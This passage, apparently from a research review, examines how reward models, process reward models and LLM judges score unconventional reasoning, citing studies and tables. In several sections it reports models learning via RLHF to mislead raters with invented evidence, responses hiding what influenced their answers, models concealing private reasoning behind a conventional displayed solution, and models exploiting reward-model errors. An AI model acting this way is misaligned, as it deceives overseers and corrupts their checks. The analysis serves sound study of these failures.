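Even a mild preference can have a strong effect during training because DeepSeek's algorithm scores answers relative to each other. For each question, it takes 16 answers, subtracts their average reward from each answer's reward and divides the result by the standard deviation of the rewards. Suppose all 16 answers are correct and 15 use only the target language, but 10% of the words in the other answer are foreign. That answer's reward is almost four standard deviations below the average. It would be just as many standard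 deviations below if half of the words were foreign, or if all 16 answers used only the target language and this one was the only wrong answer. When all the answers are correct, a small penalty can therefore affect training as much as an error normally would. A small bonus for familiar methods would work in the same way if a developer added one.

### When raters approve wrong answers

Rewarding whatever persuades a grader can also lead graders to accept wrong answers, the opposite of the alleged fault. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, studied this with two tasks. In one, a model answered a two-choice question about a long story and argued for its answer, and 35 raters had three minutes to decide whether it was right. In the other, a model wrote a program, and 10 students with Python experience had ten minutes to read and test it.

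After RLHF the models were barely more often correct, but raters approved their work more often, by 6 to 14 percentage points. The share of wrong outputs that raters accepted rose sharply:

| Task and training reward | Wrong outputs accepted before RLHF | Wrong outputs accepted after RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Story questions, reward model trained on ratings of similar arguments | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Story questions, reward model trained on general chat preferences | 46.7% | 70.2% |
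| Programming, reward for passing the two simplest tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

On the story questions, the trained models invented more plausible evidence and argued more consistently for wrong answers. Their wrong programs were less readable than before training, with fewer helper functions and more tangled logic. Raters who could not follow a program relied on a few simple tests, which it often passed. So raters do not always penalise work that is hard to follow, and they may be too generous when they have another way to check it.

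Other researchers later examined the published code and found serious problems with the story experiment. The stories averaged about 5,000 tokens, but the model received only the first 482 during training, which was usually too little to determine the answer. The reward model did not receive the story, so it could score only how convincing an argument sounded. After training, the model gave the same letter about 98% of the time.

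These researchers repeated the version based on chat preferences, but gave the full story to a different model and had it write out its reasoning. This time, accuracy rose along with the reward. When they shortened the story again but kept the other changes, accuracy was much lower but did not fall during training, so the original result had depended on more than the missing text. They did not repeat the human ratings. They also found that about 30% of the programming problems exceeded the model's input limit, but they did not rerun the programming experiment.

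Wen and colleagues replied that developers often shorten texts this way, and that withholding the story imitates raters who have no time to check a long document. The experiment is still informative about that situation. If neither the model nor the grader can find out what is true, the grader can only reward the more persuasive argument. But the experiment is weak evidence that ordinary RLHF makes models misleading.

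In an additional test that bears more directly on under-crediting, Wen and colleagues trained models with a reward for correctness alone and showed raters 160 of the outputs. Correctness improved, but approval rose only slightly or fell. On the story questions, the explanations were generally unconvincing because training had not improved them, and many raters chose "unsure". On the programming task, raters became more confident and better calibrated. A correct answer can therefore lose credit because its explanation is poor, but the raters were not rejecting valid, well-explained arguments for being unusual.

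### Private reasoning and the displayed answer

Many current models write a long chain of reasoning before the answer meant for the user. Raters who see only the answer cannot directly penalise that reasoning, so a model that counted losers in its reasoning can present the round-by-round sum instead and avoid any penalty for an unexpected solution. This does not help if raters also see the reasoning.

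When DeepSeek trained R1, its helpfulness reward model scored only the final summary, to minimise interference with the underlying reasoning. A separate harmlessness reward model scored the reasoning as well, and the language reward applied directly to the reasoning. DeepSeek had also started R1's training with thousands of examples of conversational, human-like thinking, so human habits influenced the reasoning before any reward did.

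Human preferences about mathematical arguments had little chance to influence R1 through the helpfulness score. An earlier model, DeepSeek-V3, supplied the preferences for 66,000 pairs of responses, and none of the prompts were reasoning questions. DeepSeek used preference-based rewards only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in R1's final training stage, because using them for longer could lead R1 to exploit the reward model's errors. These choices date from January 2025, and other developers may make different ones.

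Training can still discourage reasoning that is hidden from the grader, because DeepSeek's algorithm applies each reward to the whole output, including the private part. Suppose a grader deducts 0.41 points for a displayed solution that counts losers, as in the earlier example of a 60–40 preference. If private loser-counting leads to a displayed loser-counting solution 90% of the time, it lowers the model's reward by about 0.37 points on average, and training will discourage it. If the model learns to rewrite the solution conventionally every time, it avoids the deduction and can keep counting losers privately, so the penalty affects only what readers see.

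Kirchner and colleagues warn that grading a model's private reasoning directly may limit its performance and encourage it to conceal its intentions. Uesato and colleagues note that written reasoning does not necessarily represent the computation inside the model. A model penalised for writing down an unusual argument might therefore keep using the argument without writing it down.

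## Tests of reward models and of preference-trained models as judges

A reward model that scores reasoning steps can reject a valid step or accept a wrong one. Researchers who test these process reward models (PRMs) mostly find the second error. This counts against the idea that PRMs are too strict in general, but a PRM that is lenient on average can still give low scores to the few valid steps that look strange.

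### Correct solutions written another way

Song, Su and colleagues (2025) built *PRMBench*, a test of PRMs, from fully correct solutions in PRM800K. For most of the 6,216 test cases, they had GPT-4o rewrite a solution to contain errors. For 165 cases, they instead had a reasoning model called QwQ write new solutions to the same problems, and kept only the correct ones. A good PRM should accept every step of these alternatives. On these cases, the 14 PRMs averaged 95.3 out of 100, close to people's 96.2.

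This is only weak evidence that models accept unconventional reasoning. The alternative solutions contain no wrong steps, so a model that accepts everything gets full marks. R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a small general model acting as a judge, scored 100 on this part but 52.6 on the whole benchmark, where guessing scores 50. Song and colleagues also filtered out "unreasonable" solutions along with incorrect ones, which may have removed the most unconventional valid ones. They do not report how many of the remaining solutions used a different method rather than just different wording.

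Math-Shepherd had the lowest PRM score on this part, 86.1. Its developers generated its step labels automatically, so raters' preferences are unlikely to explain its harsh grading.

### Wrong steps that pass

Agrawal, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models*, compared the two kinds of mistake on the same benchmark. PRISM is their own training method, which they applied to Qwen-PRM-7B:

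| Model | Correct steps rejected | Wrong steps accepted |
|---|---|---|
| ReasonEval-7B | 4.5% | 78.8% |
| Qwen-PRM-7B | 4.3% | 69.3% |
| Qwen-PRM-7B after PRISM | 12.7% | 47.1% |
| ThinkPRM-7B | 16.7% | 49.1% |
| GPT-4o as a judge | 17.1% | 41.8% |
| GenPRM-7B | 47.8% | 26.1% |

Some of the "wrong" steps are valid, because PRMBench labels redundant steps as errors even when they are harmless. Such steps make up only about 12% of the benchmark's errors, so they can't explain rates like 69%. *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) also found that PRMs fail to penalise flawed reasoning in solutions with correct answers.

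Agrawal and colleagues attribute the leniency partly to the training data. Most steps in PRM800K are correct, so "correct" is the better guess when a model is uncertain about a step. The exception in the table is GenPRM-7B, which rejects nearly half of all correct steps. Nobody has reported whether the steps it rejects are unusual.

Agrawal and colleagues argue that accepting wrong work is the more harmful mistake. Suppose a reward model simply accepts or rejects each solution, and a developer picks one of the accepted solutions. Let *p* be the share of solutions that are correct and *f* the share of wrong solutions that the reward model accepts. If it accepts all the correct ones, the chance of picking a correct solution approaches

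$$\frac{p}{p + (1-p)f}$$

as the number of solutions grows. With *p* = 0.5 and *f* = 0.4 the limit is 71%, however many solutions the developer generates. A reward model that accepts no wrong solutions but rejects some correct ones has no such limit. The developer only needs to generate more solutions until one passes.

The proof assumes that the reward model accepts at least some correct solutions. This assumption is reasonable on average but can fail for a particular problem. If the reward model always rejects the only workable method, generating more solutions never helps.

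Rejecting valid steps slows the search, and in training it also makes the model less likely to produce those steps. A small β magnifies the effect of scoring errors in either direction. At β = 0.1, a valid step that scores 0.3 too low becomes about 20 times rarer relative to its alternatives. *Unlocking Multimodal Mathematical Reasoning via Process Reward Model* (2025) describes models that responded to step rewards by becoming conservative and concise, which helped them avoid the PRM's scrutiny. They would analyse the given conditions thoroughly and then draw the wrong conclusion.

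PRISM may make a PRM more likely to penalise unexpected solutions. It trains the PRM on pairs of steps, one correct and one wrong, that could follow the same partial solution. PRM800K supplied about 26,000 pairs. Agrawal and colleagues increased the total to roughly 220,000 by taking later steps from a solution and labelling them wrong at an earlier point. One of their examples is a step that gives the root of a quadratic equation before the simplifications that lead to it. They acknowledge that this step may be mathematically valid, and a solver who sees a shortcut would write one like it.

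They also discarded pairs where the PRM scored the correct step below the wrong one, because such pairs seemed too difficult to learn from reliably. Some of those pairs would have trained the PRM on the valid steps it undervalued most. Under PRISM, the share of correct steps that were rejected roughly tripled, though most of the newly rejected steps could be ordinary ones.

Agrawal and colleagues used the two versions of the PRM to train a small model. PRISM raised the model's accuracy on GSM8K from 31.2% to 42.5%, but on olympiad problems, where an unusual idea is more likely to be needed, accuracy went from 5.0% to 4.0%. That drop is too small to mean much, but there is no sign here that stricter step scores help on such problems.

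### Scoring a solution without the question

If reward models respond to the look of a solution more than to its logic, an unfamiliar argument could lose marks for looking wrong. Xu, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality*, investigated this by removing or changing parts of what a reward model reads. In the main comparison, a model wrote several solutions to each problem, a PRM picked one, and the researchers checked its answer. These are average accuracies over four sets of mathematics problems:

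| What the PRM read | Qwen 7B writes 16 solutions | Llama 1B writes 8 solutions |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (one solution, no selection) | 64.4% | 24.8% |
| Question and full solution | 66.5% | 33.0% |
| Solution without the question | 66.1% | 31.1% |
| Solution with another problem's question | 65.4% | 23.2% |
| Question and second half of the solution | 65.5% | 30.8% |
| Question and first half of the solution | 64.6% | 29.7% |

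Without the question, the PRM still kept about four-fifths of its benefit in both columns. Cutting the solution in half usually reduced the benefit more, and attaching the wrong question made selection for the smaller model worse than no selection at all. Scores also changed a lot when Xu and colleagues replaced the numbers in a question with random ones.

Xu and colleagues conclude that reward models judge whether a solution is coherent instead of whether it follows from the problem. They worry that such models will not handle unfamiliar solution structures well. Their results also allow a more favourable interpretation. A written solution usually repeats the important facts, so a grader can often infer the question from it. For example, "There are 64 players and each match eliminates one" is enough to check most of the loser-counting argument. A competent grader should also object when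 half the steps are missing or the solution uses the wrong numbers.

The experiment included no valid solutions with unusual structures, so it did not test whether such solutions are penalised. The results do suggest that a solution must show its steps to score well. In a separate comparison, scores changed most when the researchers removed all the steps and left only the answer. An unexpected argument might therefore score well if written out in full but badly if terse.

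### Tastes that raters did not have

The second step in the claim is that reward models reproduce the raters' preferences, but they can also exaggerate them. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) studied five features of chat answers: length, list formatting, jargon, flattery and vagueness. For each feature, they took 100 questions and had GPT-4o write two versions of an answer to each, as similar as possible except that one had more of the feature. Three people compared each pair, and the researchers tested four reward models and three LLM judges on the same pairs.

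The models disagreed with the majority of people on 39.4% of pairs. Reward models' preferences had a correlation of +0.36 with having more of a feature, compared with −0.12 for people's preferences. For jargon and vagueness, the reward models disagreed with people more than half the time.

Bharadwaj and colleagues then looked at 2,500 examples from the reward models' training data. When only one of two answers used jargon, it was the preferred answer 54.4% of the time. The reward models therefore seem to have learned a strong bias towards jargon from a slight imbalance, perhaps because jargon tended to appear alongside real expertise. Training could amplify a slight imbalance in favour of conventional solutions in the same way.

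But none of the five features is unfamiliar reasoning, and the result for jargon suggests that reward models do not always favour text that is easy to read. List formatting is more relevant to the tournament example. In the training data, a structured answer beat an unstructured one 65.5% of the time, and in the controlled pairs reward models chose the structured version 89.5% of the time. The loser-counting argument could lose only because it is two sentences of prose, while the round-by-round solution is easy to write as a list. In that case, a developer could restore the argument's score by formatting it differently.

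Reward models also penalise correct answers for sounding unsure. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) reports a test in which correct answers were prefaced with "I'm not entirely sure, but I think". Five reward models then picked the correct answer over wrong ones less often, with an average drop of 22.6%. In another test, a model expanded correct solutions to school mathematics problems from about 171 words to 477. An older reward model favoured the longer versions, but several newer ones became more likely to choose a wrong answer. Their developers had tried to remove a bias towards length and apparently overcorrected. Both penalties could fall on unconventional reasoning, since an unexpected argument often needs more explanation and the model making it may be less confident.

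Fein and colleagues also tested whether rewards depend on which language model's style an answer resembles. They measured how probable each of 4,800 chat answers was under ten language models. For each model, they subtracted the typical figure for the other nine to measure how much the answer resembled that model's writing. The correlation with reward averaged only about 0.1 in absolute value, but every reward model had correlations of 0.2 to 0.4 with some models' styles. Some of these correlations were positive and others negative.

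This shows that wording can affect a reward without any change in quality, but it is only indirect evidence that reward models favour familiar text, because subtracting the other models' figures removes most of the effect of how common a text is in general. A reward model with this bias might score an unusual argument in one model's style higher than a standard argument in another's.

Fein and colleagues reduced the biases about length and doubt with a simple correction. They compared the reward model's internal activity on, for example, long and short answers, took the average difference, and removed that component before the model computed its score. They classify sensitivity to style as too entangled with content for this correction. A bias towards familiar methods would probably be at least as hard to remove, because methods that people use often also tend to work.

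### When describing the real reasoning costs marks

A model's explanation of an answer can differ from how it reached that answer. Chua and Evans (2025), in *Are DeepSeek R1 and Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, tested whether a reward model would encourage this. They added cues to multiple-choice questions, such as a note that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is B, and looked for cases where a model changed its answer to match the cue. In some responses the model said that the cue had changed its answer, while in others it argued for the new answer without mentioning the cue.

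Chua and Evans collected pairs of responses, one admitting the cue's influence and one hiding it. Both responses in a pair gave the same answer to the same question, so a check of the final answer alone would have scored them equally. The researchers had no access to the developers' reward models, so they used GPT-4o instead. It rated each response separately from 0 to 10 and was told to give higher ratings to responses that followed the user's instructions. Excluding ties, GPT-4o gave the higher rating to the response that hid the cue's influence in 63% of pairs for Gemini's reasoning model and 71% for Qwen's.

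In one example, the question is which culture built temple mounds. The correct answer is Mississippian, but the professor's note gives Hohokam. GPT-4o gives 0 to a response that says Mississippian seems to fit best but defers to the professor, and 9 to the other response, which simply asserts that the Hohokam built the mounds.

Chua and Evans suggest that a reward model may mistake a mention of the cue for a fabrication, because it has no information that the cue changed the answer. Users may also prefer a simple response to one full of doubts. Length could explain part of the result, since the shorter response was also the one that hid the cue between 69% and 82% of the time. Some cues came with a warning not to be influenced by them, which would justify GPT-4o in marking down a response that admitted their influence. But the preference was also strong for cues without a warning.

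The same incentive could apply to valid but unconventional reasoning. For example, a model might privately solve a problem about a knockout tournament by counting the losers, then show a sum over the rounds instead. If a reward model scores the sum higher, raters will see more conventional solutions and might conclude that the model reasons conventionally.

Chua and Evans did not test whether judges penalise correct answers reached by unconventional reasoning. Deferring to a professor is weak reasoning, and most of the changed answers were wrong, so GPT-4o may have been penalising a bad argument that one response revealed. A closer test would compare two valid accounts of equal length, one describing the unusual method the model used and the other giving a standard solution it did not use. GPT-4o is also a general-purpose model given a short instruction, and the reward models that developers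 train might respond differently.

### Judges and text they find easy to predict

The fourth link in the claim is that preference-trained models also act as judges. Some evidence suggests that they favour familiar text. In *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2024) examined the tendency of LLM judges to favour their own writing, using conversations from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two models. GPT-4 agreed with people 94.5% of the time when they preferred its answer to another model's, but only 42.5% of the time when they preferred the other answer.

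To find out why, Wataoka and colleagues measured each answer's perplexity, which is low when a model can easily predict the text. They grouped pairs of answers by the difference in perplexity and compared how often the judge and people chose each one. Four of the six older open models in this test favoured the more predictable answer more strongly than people did, and so did several newer Llama models. In most of the older models, the pattern was similar whether or not the judge had written one of the answers. Wataoka and colleagues concluded that judges favour their own writing because it is familiar to them. The researchers could not test this on GPT-4, which showed the largest bias, because its perplexity was unavailable.

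Later work suggests that familiarity is only part of the explanation. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) found that judges still favoured their own answers on a coding test, even among the quarter of answers each judge found most predictable, with a ratio of 1.48 (1 would mean no bias). On a health test, the ratio for this group was only 1.03. The bias may also be smaller in larger models. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) compared judges' scores for their own answers with trusted judgements of the same answers in models from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, and found less self-preference in the larger ones.

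In mathematics, a judge that favours predictable solutions may also be using a clue to correctness. *When are likely answers right?* (2026) found that answers to which a model assigned higher probability were more often correct, and that the relationship was strongest on MATH-500. Easy problems could explain part of this relationship, since their answers tend to be both probable and right. The link between probability and correctness is another reason to look for an unfair penalty only among solutions known to be valid.

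### Following a judge through its training

Wataoka and colleagues tested finished models, so their results do not show whether the judges' preferences came from preference training. Nik Khah and Bahreini (2026), in *Is the Judge Its Twin?*, tested this by following two families of 7-billion-parameter models, OLMo-2 and Zephyr, through training. Both families have public versions from before and after each stage. In each family, a base model was trained first on example answers and then on ranked pairs with DPO. OLMo-2 also had a final stage of reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers.

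Every version wrote very short stories for ten prompts, making 1,389 stories in all. Every version then judged 200 pairs of stories by the other family. Base models often cannot follow instructions, so the researchers showed each model two stories followed by an unfinished sentence about which was better, and recorded the probabilities it gave to "A" and "B" instead of asking for a written verdict. They repeated this with the stories in the opposite order and averaged the results.

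They measured a story's surprise as the average negative log probability per token under a base model, and estimated how much each judge's choice depended on it:

$$P(\text{choose } x) = a + b\,(s_x - s_y) + c\,(\log \ell_x - \log \ell_y)$$

Here *s* is a story's surprise and ℓ its length. A negative *b* means that the judge leans towards the more predictable story. In the table, the last column converts *b* into percentage points for an average pair:

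| Model and stage | Surprise of its stories, compared with the base model's | Its lean, as a judge, towards the predictable story |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2 base | – | 2.3 points |
| OLMo-2 after example answers | −9.2% | 1.9 points |
| OLMo-2 after DPO | −7.0% | 2.6 points |
| OLMo-2 final | −7.7% | 2.8 points |
| Zephyr base | – | −0.8 points |
| Zephyr after example answers | −24.9% | −0.8 points |
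| Zephyr after DPO | −24.0% | −2.5 points |

Training made both families' writing more predictable but barely changed which stories they favoured as judges. After DPO, OLMo-2 leaned slightly further towards predictable stories, and Zephyr leaned further away from them. These estimates are uncertain because the test used only ten prompts. Nik Khah and Bahreini calculate that a trained judge's lean could have grown by up to 2.7 points on an average pair and about 5 on the widest pairs. A 2.7-point increase would roughly double OLMo-2's original lean.

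The bias is also small compared with the one Zhang and colleagues estimated from HelpSteer's raters. Near an even choice, multiplying the size of *b* by four converts it to the Bradley-Terry scale. For OLMo-2's final judge, this gives about 0.28, less than half of either HelpSteer estimate. The comparison is rough because the judge's bias was measured on stories and the raters' on everyday requests, but it gives no reason to think that judges amplify the raters' bias.

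These results are compatible with those of Wataoka and colleagues, who compared judges with people, whereas Nik Khah and Bahreini compared judges with earlier versions of themselves. A judge could favour predictable text more than people do, and could already have done so before its preference training. OLMo-2 fits this description, as its base model already leaned towards predictable stories. For such a judge, removing the raters' bias would leave most of the judge's bias in place.

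Training changed other tendencies more. When the unfinished sentence was about which story was "more creative", trained judges were more likely than base models to choose the longer one. In a basic check, one story was a scrambled copy of the other. Both base models passed, but every trained version failed when the question was about creativity. After training on example answers, Zephyr chose the scrambled copy 87% of the time. All versions passed when the question was which story was "better", so the table uses that wording.

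### Why surprising stories are hard to test fairly

The main experiment paired stories from different training stages. Later stages wrote more predictable stories, so a preference about predictability was hard to distinguish from a preference about training stage. When Nik Khah and Bahreini adjusted for stage, some of the estimates for OLMo-2 changed direction. They therefore make no claim about whether the judges favour or penalise predictable writing, and report only that they did not detect the predicted growth.

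The researchers tried to solve this by producing predictable and surprising stories from one model, the final version of Zephyr. Asking it for improbable stories did not make them less predictable. Raising the sampling temperature, which makes a model choose less likely words, worked but damaged some stories. In one, a map shows a river that the next line says has not existed for centuries. Selecting the more surprising of its ordinary stories worked a little, but two of the four they read had serious breaks in logic.

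The researchers read eight pairs of stories without knowing which story was which, and preferred the more predictable story in six of them. Because they could not separate surprise from poor quality, they did not show these pairs to any judge. A judge that rejected the surprising stories might have been right to do so. This problem also affects other research that treats low probability as a sign of originality.

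The main experiment has other limits. The models in both families are small by current standards, and the researchers cut off stories at 220 tokens, so some end mid-sentence. The judges were poor at noticing when a story answered the wrong prompt. More importantly, a judge's taste in stories may be a poor guide to how it judges mathematics. Almost anybody can follow a surprising short story if it is coherent, but a judge can reject an unfamiliar mathematical argument because it cannot follow it.

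### The same experiment with valid solutions

Surprise would be easier to separate from quality in mathematics, because an unusual solution can be provably correct. Judges could read pairs of valid solutions to the same problem, matched in length and clarity, with one using a common method and the other a rare one. A test of raters would need the same kind of pairs. Having one person write both solutions would also avoid the confusion between training stages.

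Each version of a model, from base to final, would then judge every pair in both orders. Researchers should ask it separately which solution is better and whether each is correct, to distinguish a preference from a mistake about correctness.

The judges would need a harder competence check than scrambled text. For both the familiar and the unfamiliar method, researchers could give the judge a valid solution and a copy with one false step. A judge that finds the false step only in familiar solutions has trouble following the unfamiliar method. If it finds the false step in both but still gives the valid unfamiliar solution a lower mark than the valid familiar one, bias against the method becomes a more likely explanation.

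The most informative test would compare a model just before and just after preference training. A larger penalty afterwards would suggest that this training was responsible, though not necessarily the raters' choices. To test the effect of those choices, researchers could train two copies of the earlier version on the same pairs of solutions. One copy would learn from the raters' actual choices. For the other, the preferred solution would be picked at random whenever both were valid. If only the first copy learned to penalise unfamiliar methods, the raters' choices would be responsible.

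The experiment would also need many more problems than the ten prompts in the story study. If judges' preferences varied as much between problems as they did between prompts, using 250 problems would make the margins of error about five times smaller. An upper bound of 5 points would then shrink to about 1, which would rule out most penalties large enough to matter when a judge compares two solutions. Even a one-point preference could still affect training, because a small β can magnify it.

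## Grading against a reference solution or a marking scheme

Developers can help a judge that struggles to follow an argument by giving it a correct solution to compare with, or a marking scheme that assigns points to particular steps. This helps the judge catch mistakes, but it can also lead it to mark down a valid solution for being different, even if nobody involved prefers one method to another.

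If the reference solution to the tournament problem adds up the rounds and the grader awards a point for each round, a solution that counts losers earns none of those points, because it has no rounds to add up. If the reference solution counts losers instead, the solution that adds up the rounds loses marks. Grading against a reference therefore penalises any method that differs from it, even a more familiar one. Reference solutions to ordinary exercises usually follow the standard method, but those to olympiad problems are often ingenious, so the grader could penalise a long but routine calculation.

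### One solution scored against several references

*Unveiling Fine-Grained Visual Traces* (2026) provides the clearest demonstration. It introduces STEPSTEM, a set of 283 graduate-level science, engineering and mathematics problems that combine text and images. For 72 of them, experts approved at least two correct reference solutions that used substantially different methods. The same model-written solution could receive a substantially different score depending on which reference the researchers graded it against. The paper plots the gap between the best and worst match for each model but does not give the numerical values.

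In one problem, the task is to find the angular momentum of two masses rotating about a point. One reference solution calculates each mass's contribution with vector products. The other uses the inertia tensor, a matrix that describes how the mass is distributed. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro both reached the correct answer. GPT-5.4's solution was closer to the vector method and scored 0.65 out of 1, while Gemini 3.1 Pro's was closer to the tensor method and scored 0.70. With only one reference, the researchers would have had to score one of these solutions against a method it did not use.

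To address this, the researchers score each solution against every available reference and keep the highest score. This protects an alternative method only if somebody has already written it down, and 211 of the problems have just one reference. Only one of the 30 mathematics problems has a second. The researchers also looked for alternative methods by asking Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, two of the models they tested, so the extra references may suit those models best. Keeping the highest score also gives a flawed solution more chances to resemble a correct one.

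The scoring already allows for some variation. Half of the score comes from matching a solution's steps to the reference's steps in order, and the other half from an LLM judge that looks for the reference's key points anywhere in the solution. The researchers told the judge to accept a point if the solution clearly implied it or reached the same conclusion by a different valid route. But a valid method may not need some of those points.

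The scores can also diverge sharply from correctness. Almost half of the reference steps are diagrams, and a model that writes only text gets zero for them. As a result, Gemini 3.1 Pro's solutions with correct answers averaged 42.9 out of 100, while GPT-5.4, paired with an image generator, averaged 68.8 on solutions with wrong answers. The penalty is deliberate, because the researchers wanted to measure reasoning with images, but the scores would be a poor reward for a developer who only wanted valid solutions.

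### Points for the expected steps

Human graders can also be told to reward the expected steps. Zheng, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *Unmasking Reasoning Processes*, wrote 150 mathematics problems and listed the essential steps for each. Three annotators then marked models' solutions out of 10, with up to 7 points for the share of listed steps covered and 3 for the correct answer. They could deduct up to a point each for repetition, an early error and a lack of rigour.

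Suppose the list for the tournament problem has four steps: the first round has 32 matches, each later round has half as many as the one before, there are six rounds, and the total is 63. The loser-counting argument covers only the last step, so it gets 7 × 1/4 + 3, or 4.75. A solution that covers the first three steps but adds up wrongly gets 7 × 3/4, minus 0.25 for the error in the last step, or 5.0. If the guidelines were applied literally, the wrong answer would score higher than the valid argument.

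Zheng and colleagues intend the lists to capture the structure of a solution, not its wording, and some of the listed steps are general enough to fit several methods. But a step that is essential to one method can be irrelevant to another.

Their automatic score also penalises a solution for having a different number of steps from the reference. If *r* is the difference as a fraction of the reference's length, the deduction is

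$$\min\left(3,\; 4\,\eta\, r e^{r}\right),$$

where η is 1.5 for solutions that are too short and 1 for those that are too long. A two-step solution loses the full 3 points out of ten if the reference has six steps, and even a five-step solution loses about 1.2. The score also falls by up to 5 points if the judge rejects an early step. If the judge rejected the first of the loser-counting argument's two steps, the argument would score zero.

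This makes one of Zheng and colleagues' findings harder to interpret. Of 996 solutions with correct answers, 66 scored 3 or less, and the researchers call these "lucky guesses". Many may be, but a short valid solution that the judge misunderstood would also have a correct answer and a low score.

A judge that knew only the correct final answer agreed with the annotators better than one that also had the list of steps. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, the first scored 0.608 and the second 0.436. Zheng and colleagues suggest that the judge without the list, like people, was better at recognising valid alternatives to the listed steps. The deductions for length and early errors are a less likely explanation, because adding them to the scores of the judge with the list slightly improved its correlation with the annotators. The result is surprising because the annotators'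 own guidelines rewarded the listed steps. The annotators may have applied the list more flexibly than the judge did.

### Marking schemes for proofs

For competition proofs, references and marking schemes clearly improve grading overall. Ma, Cojocaru and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs*, collected 435 proofs that three models had written for 145 problems. Experts marked each proof from 0 to 7. Gemini 2.5 Pro had written a marking scheme for each problem from the reference solution, and the experts used it as a guide but were told to credit valid alternatives. Ma and colleagues then varied what an LLM judge received. These are the results for OpenAI's o3, the most accurate of the six models they tried:

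| What o3 received with the proof | Average error, in points | Average mark compared with the experts' |
|---|---|---|
| Only the problem | 1.68 | 0.92 higher |
| Reference solution | 1.33 | 0.48 higher |
| Marking scheme | 1.07 | 0.38 lower |
| Both | 0.96 | 0.01 lower |

Without a marking scheme or reference solution, all six models graded too generously. The marking scheme alone made o3 slightly too harsh, and adding the reference solution almost eliminated this bias.

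o3 gave good proofs, those that deserved 5 to 7 points, an average of 0.8 points more when it had the reference solution and the marking scheme. The extra material mainly helped it recognise how much progress a proof had made. The few good proofs that used an unusual method could still have lost points despite the higher average, but Ma and colleagues do not report those separately.

Their instructions require the grader to put the validity of the reasoning first and to treat the marking scheme only as advice. If a proof uses a different method, the grader should match its steps to the parts of the scheme that play the same logical role. The grader should not deduct marks for using a different order, different lemmas or a correct shortcut, or for leaving out a step that the method does not need.

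When Ma and colleagues told o3 to follow the scheme strictly instead, its average error rose from 0.96 to 1.10 points and its marks fell to 0.3 below the experts'. Gemini 2.5 Pro and the smaller o4-mini had both been too generous, so strict instructions made them more accurate on average, but they became worse at ranking the proofs of a given problem. Strictness seems to have lowered their marks without improving their judgement, and a developer who used it to correct leniency could inadvertently penalise alternative methods.

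The final version of the grader takes the median of five o3 marks. That median was more than a point too low on 12.2% of proofs and more than a point too high on 10.8%. Ma and colleagues read 50 of the proofs the grader had misjudged. In one, DeepSeek R1 began a problem from the 2023 Asian Pacific Mathematics Olympiad with incorrect equations, then started again and found a valid proof. Human graders mark the final argument in such cases, but this grader counted the early errors and gave correct proofs near-zero scores. In another, o3 wrote a valid coordinate proof but mislabelled a point, and the grader treated everything that depended on that point as unproven.

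The grader did not object to the method in either case. But the first kind of error could affect unconventional reasoning indirectly, because a model may try the standard method first and turn to an unusual one only when that fails. The grader's generous marks often went to proofs that resembled the marking scheme, with the expected sections and lemmas, even when the central claim was false.

Partial credit is a more direct problem. Experts who reviewed the machine-written schemes complained that they usually awarded points for steps in the official solution. For one olympiad problem, the human-written scheme awarded points for the strength of the bound a student had proved, whatever the method. A complete alternative proof can still earn 7 points under either scheme. An incomplete one may earn nothing under the machine-written scheme, while an equally advanced attempt at the official solution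 gets 3 or 4. This would matter in training because a model's early attempts at an unfamiliar method are likely to be incomplete.

Agreement with the experts is also an imperfect test of whether the grader treats alternative solutions fairly. The experts marked with the same schemes as the grader and could consult an AI-generated judgement. When Ma and colleagues gave o3 newly generated schemes, its error rose from 0.96 to 1.16 or 1.20 points, depending on which model wrote them. Some of the grader's accuracy therefore came from sharing a scheme with the experts. If that scheme overlooked a valid approach, the grader and the experts could both mark it down, and this would count as agreement.

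### Choosing the closest reference

In *RefGrader*, Mahdavi, Mahdavinia and colleagues (2025) account for alternative methods before the marking scheme is written. They collected several solutions to each olympiad problem from an online forum and had a model group them by similarity. To grade a proof, the model finds the closest group, identifies the main ideas in a reference solution from that group, divides 7 points among them and marks the proof.

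They tested this on proofs from MathArena, a website that publishes models' attempts at mathematics competitions with marks from human judges, and on 90 proofs of problems shortlisted for the International Mathematical Olympiad. These are the average errors in points out of 7:

| Grading method | MathArena | Olympiad shortlist |
|---|---|---|
| No reference | 2.32 | 1.76 |
| Closest reference only | 2.27 | 1.58 |
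| Closest reference and a marking scheme | 1.49 | 1.26 |
| Closest reference and a scheme based on milestones | 1.26 | 1.20 |

Giving every proof the average mark would have produced an error of 1.87 on MathArena, and the grader without a reference did worse than that. It was mostly too lenient, and almost never gave less than 3 points, even to proofs that made no progress. A reference alone hardly helped on MathArena, and most of the improvement came from the marking scheme.

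The milestone version gives points for proving an intermediate result from the reference solution, or an equivalent result. This is fairer to alternative proofs than rewarding particular steps, because a proof can reach the same result in its own way, but it doesn't help a proof that never needs the result. The grader also picks the closest group of references even when none of them uses the proof's method, so a proof with a new method would still be compared with solutions that use a different one.

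Every version, including the one without references, was good at separating complete proofs from incomplete ones. Mahdavi and colleagues explain that judging progress in an unfinished proof is harder, because a grader may not know how to complete the proof by the method the proof uses. This suggests a different way to protect unconventional proofs, in which a grader first checks whether a proof is complete and valid on its own terms, and uses references only to award partial credit if it finds a gap. Strong graders might manage this, but a grader that cannot follow an unusual argument would still compare it with the references.

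### When the reference is wrong

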